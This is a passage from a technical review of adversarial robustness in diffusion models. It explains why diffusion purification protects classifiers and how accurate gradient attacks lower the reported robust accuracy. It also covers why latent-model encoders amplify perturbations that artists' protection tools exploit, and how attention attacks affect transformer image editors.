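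Nie and colleagues also proved that the distance between the purified picture and the clean one is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. At t* = 0.1, one of those terms exceeds 26 on the −1 to 1 scale, where an 8/255 perturbation has a length of at most 3.5. The limit therefore allows purification to move a picture much further from the original than the attack did.

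### Purified pictures end up further from the originals

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested both accounts. They attacked CIFAR-10 photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, then purified them. The average distance from the clean originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and the largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

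Distances also grew with two other samplers, with other attacks, on ImageNet, and when random noise replaced the attack. Purification also changes clean photographs, because the purifier redraws fine detail whether or not an image has been tampered with. These results rule out the first account, at least for the purifiers Liu and Wei tested.

The second account did better. Liu and Wei compared the collections using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in the features of an image-recognition network. Purification brought the attacked collection closer to the clean one, but across purifiers and noise amounts, a lower FID didn't consistently go with higher robustness. The shift toward the clean collection therefore doesn't explain why one purifier protects a classifier better than another.

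*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in maps of how purifiers respond to small local changes. Few places on the maps returned to their original response. More often, the purifier smoothed the perturbation into a consistent change in one direction.

### Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system still classifies correctly after an attack. In the standard test, the attacker has the weights of both the purifier and the classifier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to zero under an 8/255 attack. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent for DiffPure.

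That figure depends on how well the attacker can calculate the gradient through the whole purifier. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles. The purifier applies a deep network up to hundreds of times, so the gradient can vanish or explode on its way back through thousands of layers. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Each run also draws new noise, which makes the gradient noisy.

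To save memory, Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the first calculation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated gradients directly through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38 per cent with the adjoint method and 46.84 per cent with direct gradients. They also found that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was less effective than projected gradient ascent with gradients averaged over several noise draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues later found that a bug in AutoAttack's version for random defences had made such defences look stronger than they were.

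Two other re-evaluations gave nearly the same result. Kang and colleagues reached 46.88 per cent with a loss that increases the difference between the pictures in the denoising run and their counterparts in the noising run. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier tests insufficient, and Liu and Wei cite its estimate as 45.83 per cent.

The scoring rule also affects measured robustness, because a random purifier can fail on one run and succeed on the next. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved the attacked pictures, purified each one 50 times and scored the combined prediction. By this measure, DiffPure kept 61.57 per cent accuracy against the earlier DiffAttack method, compared with the published 46.88 per cent. It kept 42.75 per cent against their own attack, which uses exact gradients. They computed these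 gradients by saving only the intermediate pictures and recalculating each step when needed.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier code for computing exact gradients. In one case, rounding could make the backward calculation evaluate the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward one. With these errors fixed and one purification per picture, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05 per cent. In another test with ten purifications per picture, it was 39.45 per cent by majority vote and 17.19 per cent if any failure among the ten counted as a successful attack.

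The estimates therefore agree better than they first seem to. When the attack uses accurate gradients and runs long enough, and each picture is purified once, a classifier protected by DiffPure labels a little under half of the attacked pictures correctly. Scores near 17 per cent come from stricter tests, in which the attacker gets several tries or knows the noise in advance.

Newer purifiers have again been tested with incomplete gradients. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the attacked picture only to guide the sampler, and its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 92 per cent. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original tests left the guidance out of the gradient because differentiating through it requires second derivatives. When they included it, robust accuracy fell to 26 per cent by majority vote. *TARO* (2026) derives the same need for second derivatives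 for any purifier that runs its own optimisation on the picture.

Testing has since become stricter. *NADD* (2026) introduces another purifier and tests it with Lee and Kim's protocol, averaging gradients over 20 noise draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read. To check whether its attacks had run for long enough, it also ran longer ones, which lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. Even with a perturbation budget of 128/255, enough to turn a page almost uniformly grey, the two purifiers kept accuracies of 30 and 35 per cent on ten pages. The attacks were probably still missing effective perturbations, unless guessing would give similar accuracy.

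### Why averaged gradients still miss

A purifier's output depends on all the noise drawn during a run. Liu and Wei purified one picture with many different sets of noise and found that the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the picture within the attack budget, the correlation was 0.93. The noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the differences between inputs did.

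An attacker who calculates a gradient with one set of noise is attacking a different function from the one that will process the picture. In Liu and Wei's tests, perturbations optimised for two different sets of noise had a correlation of 0.08. When they optimised an attack for one set and tested it on another, the purifier kept 77.4 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many noise draws. The resulting perturbation works well on average across draws, but the image is purified with only one. Liu and Wei found that averaging raised the correlation with the best perturbation for the actual noise from 0.08 to only 0.17.

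A simplified calculation shows why more averaging has limited value. Suppose that the best directions for any two noise draws have a cosine similarity of c. The average of N such directions then has a similarity to the best direction for a new draw of

c / √(c + (1 − c)/N)

With c = 0.08, this is 0.08 for one draw and about 0.23 for 20, and it can't exceed √c, or about 0.28, however many draws are averaged. Averaging removes the differences between draws, but the part they share is small.

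Liu and Wei used a simple geometric model to explain how a poor direction affects the result. They assumed that each picture has one especially harmful direction around it, and that a perturbation fools the classifier only if its component along that direction exceeds a threshold. The successful directions then form a cap on a sphere. They tested this on 1,000 pictures by gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial one. Accuracy typically dropped from 75 to 25 per cent over about a ninth of the way, which is consistent with the sharp edge the model predicts. Across different attacks, the benefit of randomness also shrank as the attack direction came closer to the best one. However, none of the attacks they tried had a similarity to the best direction between 0.2 and 1, so the relationship is untested in that range.

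Researchers disagree about whether attacking only some purification runs works better than averaging over all of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all noise creates a "gradient dilemma", so they attack only the runs that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented this selective attack with corrected gradients and found almost no advantage over the ordinary one. Under majority voting, the two attacks differed by 3 images out of 256 on DiffPure, and the selective attack did clearly worse on another purifier. Much of its earlier advantage may have come from gradient errors in the attacks it was compared with.

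### Robustness with fixed noise

Fixing the noise separates the protection due to randomness from the protection due to denoising. The attacker optimises against one set of noise arrays, and the purifier uses the same set in the test. Liu and Wei found that, with the random sampler DDPM (Ho and colleagues), this reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.9 to 23.7 per cent. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent.

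The ImageNet figure is probably too high because Liu and Wei calculated gradients for that test as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this approximation works for simple filters but poorly for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean pictures substantially.

Liu, Liu and colleagues revealed the noise to the attacker in stages. Their purifier also used DDPM, with a smaller network than DiffPure's.

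- With no knowledge of the noise, the attack left 47.27 per cent of pictures correctly classified.
- Knowing the noise added at the start reduced this to 45.41 per cent.
- Knowing only the noise added during denoising reduced it to 35.25 per cent.
- Knowing both reduced it to 16.80 per cent.

A purifier that added noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. Most of the protection therefore depends on hiding at least some of the noise from the attacker.

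These experiments give different estimates of how much protection randomness provides. Liu and Wei measured their 48-point drop against a baseline attack without averaging, which is weaker than the best available. Averaging alone lowered their CIFAR-10 figure to 59.3 per cent. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a stronger baseline attack with averaging and found a drop of 30 points, which is a fairer estimate.

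The earlier *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) credited DiffPure's robustness to its denoising rather than its randomness. It reports that DiffPure kept 67 per cent robust accuracy with a fixed seed, compared with 88 per cent with random noise. But 88 per cent is far above DiffPure's original score, so the attack was probably too weak to show how much the randomness mattered.

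In practice, an attacker would rarely know the noise unless the random number generator's seed leaked or was predictable, so random noise gives some protection against a single attempt. That protection weakens if the attacker can resubmit the same picture, as Kassis and colleagues' scores for ten purifications show.

The two sources of protection, denoising and random noise, can be strengthened separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the denoiser further on adversarial perturbations, which raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96 to 62.11 per cent in their standard test. This training also made their purifiers more robust when the attacker knew the noise, so it improved the denoising itself. Adding extra noise during sampling raised DiffPure's robust accuracy to 59.77 per cent but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by four percentage points.

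### Compression of the space around a picture

The protection that remains with fixed noise comes from compression. Liu and Wei measured the average distance of slightly perturbed versions of a picture from their centre. This radius was 1.00 before purification, 0.24 after purification with fixed noise, and 3.28 after purification with varying noise. With fixed noise, the purifier therefore shrinks the whole neighbourhood to about a quarter of its original radius and moves it to a new place that depends mainly on the noise.

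Liu and Wei call the purified clean picture, f(x₀; ξ), the anchor point. The compression rate is the sensitivity ratio from earlier, applied to the whole purifier with the noise fixed:

CR = ‖f(x₀ + η; ξ) − f(x₀; ξ)‖ / ‖η‖

The comparison is with the purified clean picture, not the original, so a purifier can compress strongly and still move every picture far from the original. Liu and Wei average the compression rate over random perturbations about the size of an attack, so measuring it requires no gradients.

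They measured this average for three samplers, using different amounts of noise. DDPM adds noise both at the start and during denoising. The reverse-only version omits the starting noise, and DDIM omits the noise during denoising. Each cell below gives the compression rate followed by the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed noise. The column headings give the step, out of 1000, at which denoising starts.

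| Sampler | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552; 0.1% | 0.420; 1.0% | 0.299; 8.6% | 0.231; 23.7% | 0.201; 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.461; 0.6% | 0.355; 3.5% | 0.248; 18.5% | 0.195; 34.9% | 0.177; 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641; 0.1% | 0.499; 0.4% | 0.364; 2.2% | 0.281; 10.9% | 0.241; 15.6% |

Robustness is close to zero until the rate falls to about 0.3, and then it rises steeply. Different samplers with similar rates have similar robustness. For example, DDPM at step 50 and DDIM at step 100 have rates of 0.299 and 0.281, and robust accuracies of 8.6 and 10.9 per cent. The reverse-only purifier compresses more than the other two at every step and is also the most robust, although it adds no noise at the start. This is further evidence that the classifier's protection here doesn't come from noise washing out the perturbation.

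The classifier determines the shape of this relationship. Each picture has a smallest perturbation that can fool it, and the purifier shrinks the attacker's perturbation before it reaches the classifier. At a compression rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 has about the same effect as one of 1.8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which the reduced perturbation is too small to fool the classifier, and this share rises along an S-shaped curve as compression gets stronger.

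Liu and Wei predicted robustness from the classifier's tolerances and the measured compression rates, without attacking the purifier. They predicted 26.0 per cent for DDPM at step 100 and measured 23.7. For the reverse-only version they predicted 40.9 per cent and measured 34.9, and for DDIM they predicted 10.6 and measured 10.9. The two overestimates may arise because the compression rate is an average over random directions, whereas an attacker can search for directions that the purifier compresses less.

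### The convergent score field

Adding the starting noise causes little of the compression. If two pictures receive the same noise, their difference shrinks only because the noising formula reduces contrast, by no more than about a tenth at t* = 0.1. The rest of the compression takes place during denoising. For a picture with d pixel values, Liu and Wei's formula for the average rate of one denoising step can be written as

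CRₜ ≈ (1 + βₜ ∇·s / d) / √(1 − βₜ)

Here βₜ is the share of noise variance at step t, as before, and s is the score. If the divergence ∇·s is negative, the score field is convergent, meaning that it pushes neighbouring points towards each other. The denominator is close to 1, so a sufficiently negative divergence brings the rate below 1. The shrinkage then compounds over successive steps.

In the earlier single-pixel example, the score points towards the mean from either side. Two nearby values therefore move inwards and the gap between them narrows, even if both are far from the mean. In the same way, a purifier can shrink the differences between pictures without bringing either close to its clean original.

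### Why changes along the image manifold survive

The score field shrinks differences between inputs more in some directions than in others. In Liu and Wei's Gaussian model, a small step of size h multiplies a difference along a direction with variance λ by 1 − h/λ, so differences shrink fastest in the directions where training images vary least, as in the Gaussian shrinkage described earlier. Near the image manifold, low-variance directions point away from the manifold and high-variance directions run along it.

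A change along the manifold turns one plausible picture into another, for instance by slightly altering an object's shape. The denoiser should not remove such changes, because doing so consistently would also erase real differences between photographs. Liu and Wei derive a compression rate close to 1 at each denoising step for these directions.

Random perturbations mostly point off the manifold because it has few dimensions. Liu and Wei cite an estimate of about 30 for CIFAR-100, whose images have 3,072 values each. About 1 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length, or 10 per cent of its length, would then lie along the manifold, so even a purifier that removed everything else would have a compression rate of about 0.1. When Liu and Wei tracked a random perturbation through the denoising steps, it shrank fast at first and then more slowly as the remainder became more aligned with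 the manifold. The slowdown didn't exactly match the Gaussian prediction, so a single Gaussian doesn't describe real images near the manifold well.

An attacker might therefore do better with changes that resemble natural variation between pictures. Kassis and colleagues tested smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. They constrained the changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a per-pixel limit, so the results aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues explain that noise easily masks abrupt changes to single pixels but not smooth ones. Their result also fits the compression account, because natural pictures vary most in their coarse structure, though they didn't measure how much of each change lay along the manifold.

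Kassis and colleagues also argue that an attack through the purifier steers the denoiser as well as exploiting the classifier behind it. In their proof they describe the attack as modifying the denoiser's parameters, but the weights are frozen. The attack instead changes the network's input, and therefore its output at every later step. Purified pictures would follow the natural distribution only if the learned score stayed accurate on adversarially optimised inputs, which training doesn't guarantee.

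A purifier's training data affects how well it removes attacks. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained only on photographs of food. On unattacked pictures, the classifier was 82.75 per cent accurate with this purifier and 90.79 per cent accurate with one trained on CIFAR-10. Under attack, its accuracy was 7.65 per cent with the food purifier and 35.48 per cent with the CIFAR-10 one. A purifier trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures did about as well as the CIFAR-10 one. A diffusion model can therefore leave unfamiliar pictures largely recognisable but fail to remove adversarial changes from them. One possible reason is that the food model's score field converges in the wrong directions for CIFAR-10 pictures, but Du and colleagues didn't measure the food model's compression rate.

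## Why the image encoder is easier to disturb than the denoiser

When someone edits a photograph with a latent diffusion model, the encoder processes the photograph before any noise is added, and the denoiser and decoder work only with the resulting code. An adversarial perturbation therefore reaches the encoder with no noise to mask it, whereas in a pixel-space model noise masks the perturbation before any network processes it. The encoder was trained on clean pictures, so its training didn't teach it to suppress small disturbances.

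### Amplification in the encoder

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, measured how far adversarial perturbations move the code. They perturbed anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits with three existing methods. For each picture x with code z, they rescaled pixels and codes to comparable ranges and calculated

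amplification = max |z′ − z| / max |x′ − x|

where x′ is the perturbed picture, z′ is its code, and each maximum is the largest change to any single value. The ratio reached about 10. With a ratio of 10, a perturbation of 8/255 changes at least one value of the code by about 31 per cent of its range.

Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a much larger change in the encoder's output. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a picture 512 pixels square into a code with 16,384 values, or one for every 48 pixel values. Suppose one code value is a weighted sum of 48 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.2 or −0.2. An attacker raises the pixel values with positive weights by 8/255, or about 0.031, and lowers the others by the same amount. All 48 changes move the sum in the same direction, for a total of 48 × 0.2 × 0.031, or 0.30, which is 9.6 times the change to each pixel value. If the signs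 of the changes were random, most of them would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by only √48 × 0.2 × 0.031, or 0.043.

Real encoders are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they also respond far more to adversarial changes than to random ones. *CAT* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of adversarial perturbation with Gaussian noise clipped to the same 16/255 limit, and all nine moved the code further than the noise did. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) found that as random noise in a picture increased, the relative error grew about 40 times more slowly in the code than in the pixels. The encoder therefore damps random noise and amplifies mainly the patterns that an optimiser finds.

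The factor of 10 compares changes to single values. The total length of the change grows much less, because the code has 48 times fewer values than the picture. If every pixel changes by the full amount, the total length grows by a factor of at most 10/√48, or about 1.4. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each code value, and the model draws the code at random from that distribution. *VOID* (2026) puts the encoder's sensitivity at about 0.8 for the means and 6.5 for the standard deviations. The estimate of 0.8 might be lower because it refers to total length, in which case it would be compatible with a tenfold change in single values.

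Artists' protection tools rely on the encoder's sensitivity. Glaze, a tool for artists, and PhotoGuard, which protects photographs from editing, both look for a faint perturbation that moves a picture's code towards that of a chosen target picture y. They do this by increasing

−‖E(x) − E(y)‖²

where E is the encoder. Glaze uses a target in a different artistic style, and PhotoGuard can use a plain grey image. Mist, another protection tool, uses a repeating pattern as its target and also tries to increase the error in the denoiser's noise estimate. These protections can be removed, and Xue and Chen managed to do so for every one they tested.

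### Evidence that the denoiser still works

Xue and colleagues argue that the encoder causes most of the damage even in attacks that seem to target the denoiser. AdvDM, for example, changes the pixels to increase the model's own training loss, but the gradient of that loss also runs through the encoder. When they decoded the attacked codes without any denoising, the pictures had the same flaws as the edited ones, so the flaws were already in the codes before the denoiser ran. The AdvDM pictures were distorted and garishly coloured, while the PhotoGuard and Mist pictures resembled the target picture.

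The gradient itself provides more evidence. Leaving out constant factors, the chain rule gives the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels as the average of

(ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂zₜ · ∂zₜ/∂x

where zₜ is the noisy code, ε is the noise and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it. The middle factor describes how the estimate changes when the denoiser's input changes. Xue and colleagues simply left this factor out. That halved the cost of computing a perturbation without making it any less effective. An attack that exploited weaknesses in the denoiser should have needed this factor. They also found that *reducing* the training loss protects pictures, because the edited results come out blurred. So an attack can spoil an edit even while making the denoiser's noise estimates more accurate.

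Xue and colleagues then bypassed the encoder and attacked the code directly. They let each value change by up to 0.5 on the rescaled range, nearly ten times the pixel budget and about as much as the encoder's amplification produces. The denoiser's noise estimates remained reasonable. The researchers suggest that the random noise in the denoiser's input makes it hard to fool.

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on codes they had attacked directly. These codes decoded to pictures with an unexpected change of style. The fine-tuned model generated almost the same pictures, so it had learned the altered codes accurately.

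Peng and colleagues obtained a similar result with perturbations that had passed through the encoder. They fine-tuned a model on a single picture until the model had memorised it, then measured how closely the model reproduced the encoder's code for the picture. The model reproduced codes distorted by the nine protections about as accurately as codes of clean or slightly noisy pictures. The experiment used only one photograph of one person, but both fine-tuning methods they tried gave similar results.

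A latent model can fail even when its denoiser works properly. If the encoder produces a distorted code, that code represents a different picture, and the denoiser can't detect the error because it has no access to the original pixels.

If the fault lies in the encoder, adjusting it should help more than adjusting the decoder. Peng and colleagues tested this with contrastive adversarial training, which adjusts the encoder, the decoder or both to reconstruct protected pictures more accurately. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected photographs of celebrities and scored how closely the generated faces resembled the real people. Averaged over the nine protections, the score was 0.35 with the original encoder and decoder, 0.36 with only the decoder adjusted, 0.55 with only the encoder adjusted and 0.63 with both adjusted.

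The decoder contributes to the visible damage, though less than the encoder. Peng and colleagues' score for image quality rose from 0.33 to 0.42 with an adjusted decoder and to 0.56 with an adjusted encoder. They conclude that adjusting the decoder alone has little or no effect, which is true of the resemblance score but not of the image quality score.

### Latent and pixel-space models under the same attack

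A model without an encoder should be much harder to disturb. Xue and Chen tested this on three latent and three pixel-space models. They attacked pictures by using projected gradient ascent to increase each model's training loss, then edited both the attacked pictures and the originals by adding a moderate amount of noise and denoising. They used a subset of ImageNet for the models trained on it, and 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits for the others.

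Their main measure was FID. If an image-recognition network's features have mean m₁ and covariance matrix C₁ in one set of pictures, and m₂ and C₂ in the other, then

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A score of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and higher scores mean that they differ more. Here one set contained edited pictures and the other contained pictures from the relevant collection, so a rise in FID means that the attack made the edits less like ordinary pictures.

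| Model | Type | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

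With an attack budget of 8/255, FID rose by 134 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by at most 2 for the pixel-space models. Doubling the budget to 16/255 barely affected the pixel-space models. Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks, one of which calculates gradients through the whole editing process, but neither worked on these models.

FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss changes to individual ones. Xue and Chen also report LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, which is 0 for identical pictures. At 16/255, the attack raised the LPIPS between edits and originals from 0.20 to 0.62 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It rose much less for the pixel-space models, from 0.15 to 0.21 for DeepFloyd's second stage and from 0.21 to 0.26 for Guided Diffusion.

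The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder, since the models also differ in size, resolution and training data. DeepFloyd's second stage also had a clean guide to the overall content, because it enlarges a picture using a 64-by-64-pixel copy that the attack left unchanged. But Guided Diffusion was just as stable without such a guide. Together with the direct attacks on codes, these results make the encoder the most likely explanation for the gap.

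### Why attacks on the U-Net fade

The denoisers in these pixel-space models are U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks its input through downsampling blocks, processes it at low resolution, and enlarges it through upsampling blocks. Skip connections carry detail directly from the early blocks to the late ones.

Yang and colleagues attacked the training loss of a pixel-space model and compared the output of each block for clean and attacked pictures. The outputs differed very little in the downsampling and middle blocks. A large difference appeared partway through the upsampling blocks, but it had mostly disappeared by the end. They suggest that the skip connections weaken the disturbance by bringing in detail from early blocks that the attack had barely affected. They didn't test this explanation by removing the connections.

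They give two other reasons why such models are hard to attack. First, the weights stay frozen. Fine-tuning on attacked pictures can train errors into a model, but a single edit doesn't change what the model learned from clean pictures. This can't be the main reason for the gap Xue and Chen found, because their latent models also had frozen weights. Second, a diffusion model settles the overall layout of a picture at high noise levels. An edit or purification that starts at a lower noise level takes the layout from the supplied picture, so the attacker can change mostly fine detail.

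### Attacking the denoiser's features

These attacks all tried to increase the training loss, which may be a poor target. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead targeted the features in the middle block of the U-Net. They added noise to the original and the attacked picture, ran both through the frozen denoiser, and changed the attacked picture to increase the distance between the two sets of features. They measured this distance with the same Gaussian formula as in FID. They did not know which noise level the editor would later choose.

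The experiment used 30 pictures for each of three small pixel-space models, which were trained on churches, cats and faces. Each original picture and its attacked version were edited with the same random seed. In the table, the first number in each cell is the LPIPS between the original and attacked pictures, and the second is the LPIPS between their edits.

| Attack | Churches | Cats | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
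| Pixel-space model, training loss | 0.73; 0.17 | 0.65; 0.10 | 0.64; 0.02 |
| Pixel-space model, features | 0.26; 0.40 | 0.29; 0.39 | 0.36; 0.40 |
| Pixel-space model, features, smoother search | 0.13; 0.33 | 0.09; 0.18 | 0.12; 0.24 |
| Latent model, features, smoother search | 0.20; 0.66 | 0.16; 0.64 | 0.14; 0.63 |

The attacks on the training loss left obvious noise in the pictures, but editing removed most of it. The attacks on the features changed the edits more than they had changed the inputs. The "smoother search" rows show a version of the attack that adjusts the image's encoding in a separate autoencoder instead of the pixels, which makes the changes look more natural. That autoencoder only helps construct the attack, and the pixel-space model still receives ordinary pixels.

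### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies found that increasing the training loss hardly affects pixel-space models, but they otherwise tested different threats. Xue and Chen limited the change to each pixel value. Shih and colleagues set no per-pixel limit and instead limited how much the picture changed as measured by an image-recognition network. Xue and Chen mainly tested whether edits still resembled ordinary pictures, while Shih and colleagues tested whether an attack changed the edit of a particular picture. An attack that turned one realistic church into another would therefore count as a success only on Shih and colleagues' measure.

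The looser limit explains only part of the difference, because the choice of target also matters. In a controlled comparison on the church model, Shih and colleagues ran both attacks with the smoother search and the same constraint on similarity. Both attacks made equally visible changes, producing pictures with an LPIPS of 0.13 from the originals. The edits differed by 0.08 when the attack targeted the training loss and by 0.33, about four times as much, when it targeted the features.

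This result weakens the broader claim that pixel-space diffusion models are robust. Xue and Chen had shown only that these models resist attacks developed for latent models. The result also casts some doubt on the evidence from direct attacks on latent codes. Those attacks also targeted the training loss, so the denoiser inside a latent model might be less robust to an attack on its features.

Even so, the encoder is still easier to disturb than the denoiser. With the smoother search, the attack on features changed the latent model's edits 2 to 3.5 times as much as the pixel-space models' edits, although the changes to the latent model's inputs were only slightly larger. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their results on pixel-space models don't match those on latent ones. Neither study tested the attack on features, with an 8/255 limit, on a large pixel-space model such as DeepFloyd,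 so it is still unknown how much the lack of an encoder protects a model against the best attack.

### Newer image editors

Many recent editors replace the U-Net with a transformer, which divides pictures into small patches called tokens and uses attention to exchange information between them. They also use the supplied picture differently from older editing methods, which cover it with noise. FLUX.1 Kontext, for example, encodes the supplied picture and gives the denoiser the resulting tokens without added noise, next to the noisy tokens of the picture being generated.

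An attack that passes through an encoder can still be weak. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) found that using such an attack to increase the training loss of FLUX.1 Kontext caused only slight blur and changes in lighting, and faces remained recognisable. When they manually blocked attention from the generated picture to the supplied one, the output followed only the text. They then computed perturbations that reduce this attention, which lowered the accuracy of face recognition on the edited pictures by more than 70 per cent.

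Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, obtained a stronger effect with perturbations that increase attention to the supplied picture instead of reducing it. For each token of the generated picture, attention to the text, the generated picture and the supplied picture adds up to one. Reducing attention to the supplied picture therefore leaves more for the text, and the editor can still follow the instruction by generating a new picture. Increasing it makes the editor copy the supplied picture rather than change it. Across two editors, this reduced the average share of successful edits from 81.4 to 24.0 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent for the method of Shen and colleagues.

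Attacks on the encoder still work on some of these models. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) recomputed two older encoder attacks for each editor's own encoder and compared them with a new attack that spreads attention evenly, so that the editor can't pick out particular details. It used the budget for each attack that best balanced protection against visible damage. A language model judged the following shares of 300 benchmark edits successful.

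| Attack | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 57% |
| Encoder, towards a target (PhotoGuard) | 10% at 16/255 | 33% at 32/255 |
| Encoder, away from the original (EditShield) | 11% at 8/255 | 19% at 32/255 |
| Attention (VETO) | 3% at 4/255 | 13% at 8/255 |

Shen and colleagues' claim that earlier protections are useless against transformer editors is too strong for FLUX.2. But the attack on attention was more effective on both models, with a smaller perturbation budget. Its perturbations also pass through the encoder, and the rate of successful edits doesn't measure how far they moved the code. The encoder may still be amplifying them, and attention may be a better target for the optimiser than the code.

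Perturbations can also carry over between generations of latent models. *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 protected pictures against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and did so better than PhotoGuard's. Some of the newest editors process the picture and the instruction with a shared vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. *DiE-VL* (2026) attacks that network without access to the generator behind it, so the target is again an encoder that processes the picture before any noise is added.

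Pixel-space models have become competitive again. *PixelDiT* (2025) describes a transformer that works directly on pixels at about 1024 × 1024 and comes close to the best latent models on tests of how well images match their prompts. It has no encoder, so it should avoid the amplification described here. But the only pixel-space models tested by Xue and Chen, and by Shih and colleagues, were U-Nets, so their results may not apply to a pixel-space transformer.

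## How repeated denoising pulls unfamiliar images towards the training data

If someone adds very little noise to a photograph of a cat and regenerates it with a diffusion model trained only on human faces, the result should still be the cat. With more noise, the result should combine the cat's broad layout with the fine detail of faces, and with a great deal of noise it should be a new human face.

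### Regenerating a partly noised picture

The Gaussian formulas show how the noise level determines what remains. For one component of the photograph, let a be its deviation from the average face and λ the variance of the training faces along that direction. Adding noise of standard deviation σ and running the deterministic sampler turns the deviation into

√(λ/(λ + σ²)) · (a + σε)

where ε is a standard normal draw. The part with a is what remains of the photograph. The part with ε is new, and has variance λσ²/(λ + σ²). For an ordinary face, a² averages λ, so the two parts together have variance λ again. The sampler therefore replaces the variation it removes with an equal amount of variation typical of faces, and the result needn't look blurred or damaged.

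The random sampler keeps less of the input. With a perfect denoiser, it randomly draws one of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. These draws average to the one-step denoised estimate, so on average only λ/(λ + σ²) of the deviation remains.

| Noise added (σ) | Broad component (λ = 4), deterministic | Broad component, random | Fine component (λ = 0.01), deterministic | Fine component, random |
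|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 94% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 3.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

At σ = 2, either sampler would keep much of a dark background but almost none of the fur. A Gaussian model can't predict where a nose or an eye will appear, so the table only describes how the original image fades.

*From Gist to Verbatim* (Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues, 2026) measured partial regeneration on a real model, though with familiar subjects. The researchers took 20 edited pictures of faces, added noise up to step 800 of 1000, and denoised them with Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a prompt. They compared pictures by the cosine distance between their features in an image-recognition network, which is 0 when the features match. The outputs were 0.40 from the edited pictures and 0.66 from the unedited pictures of the same people.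 Even this much noise left information about the particular input, but the outputs were far from copies.

### Restoring a picture from incomplete measurements

In partial regeneration, the input affects only the starting point. Restoration methods also use it during the run. They start from a damaged measurement

y = Ax + η

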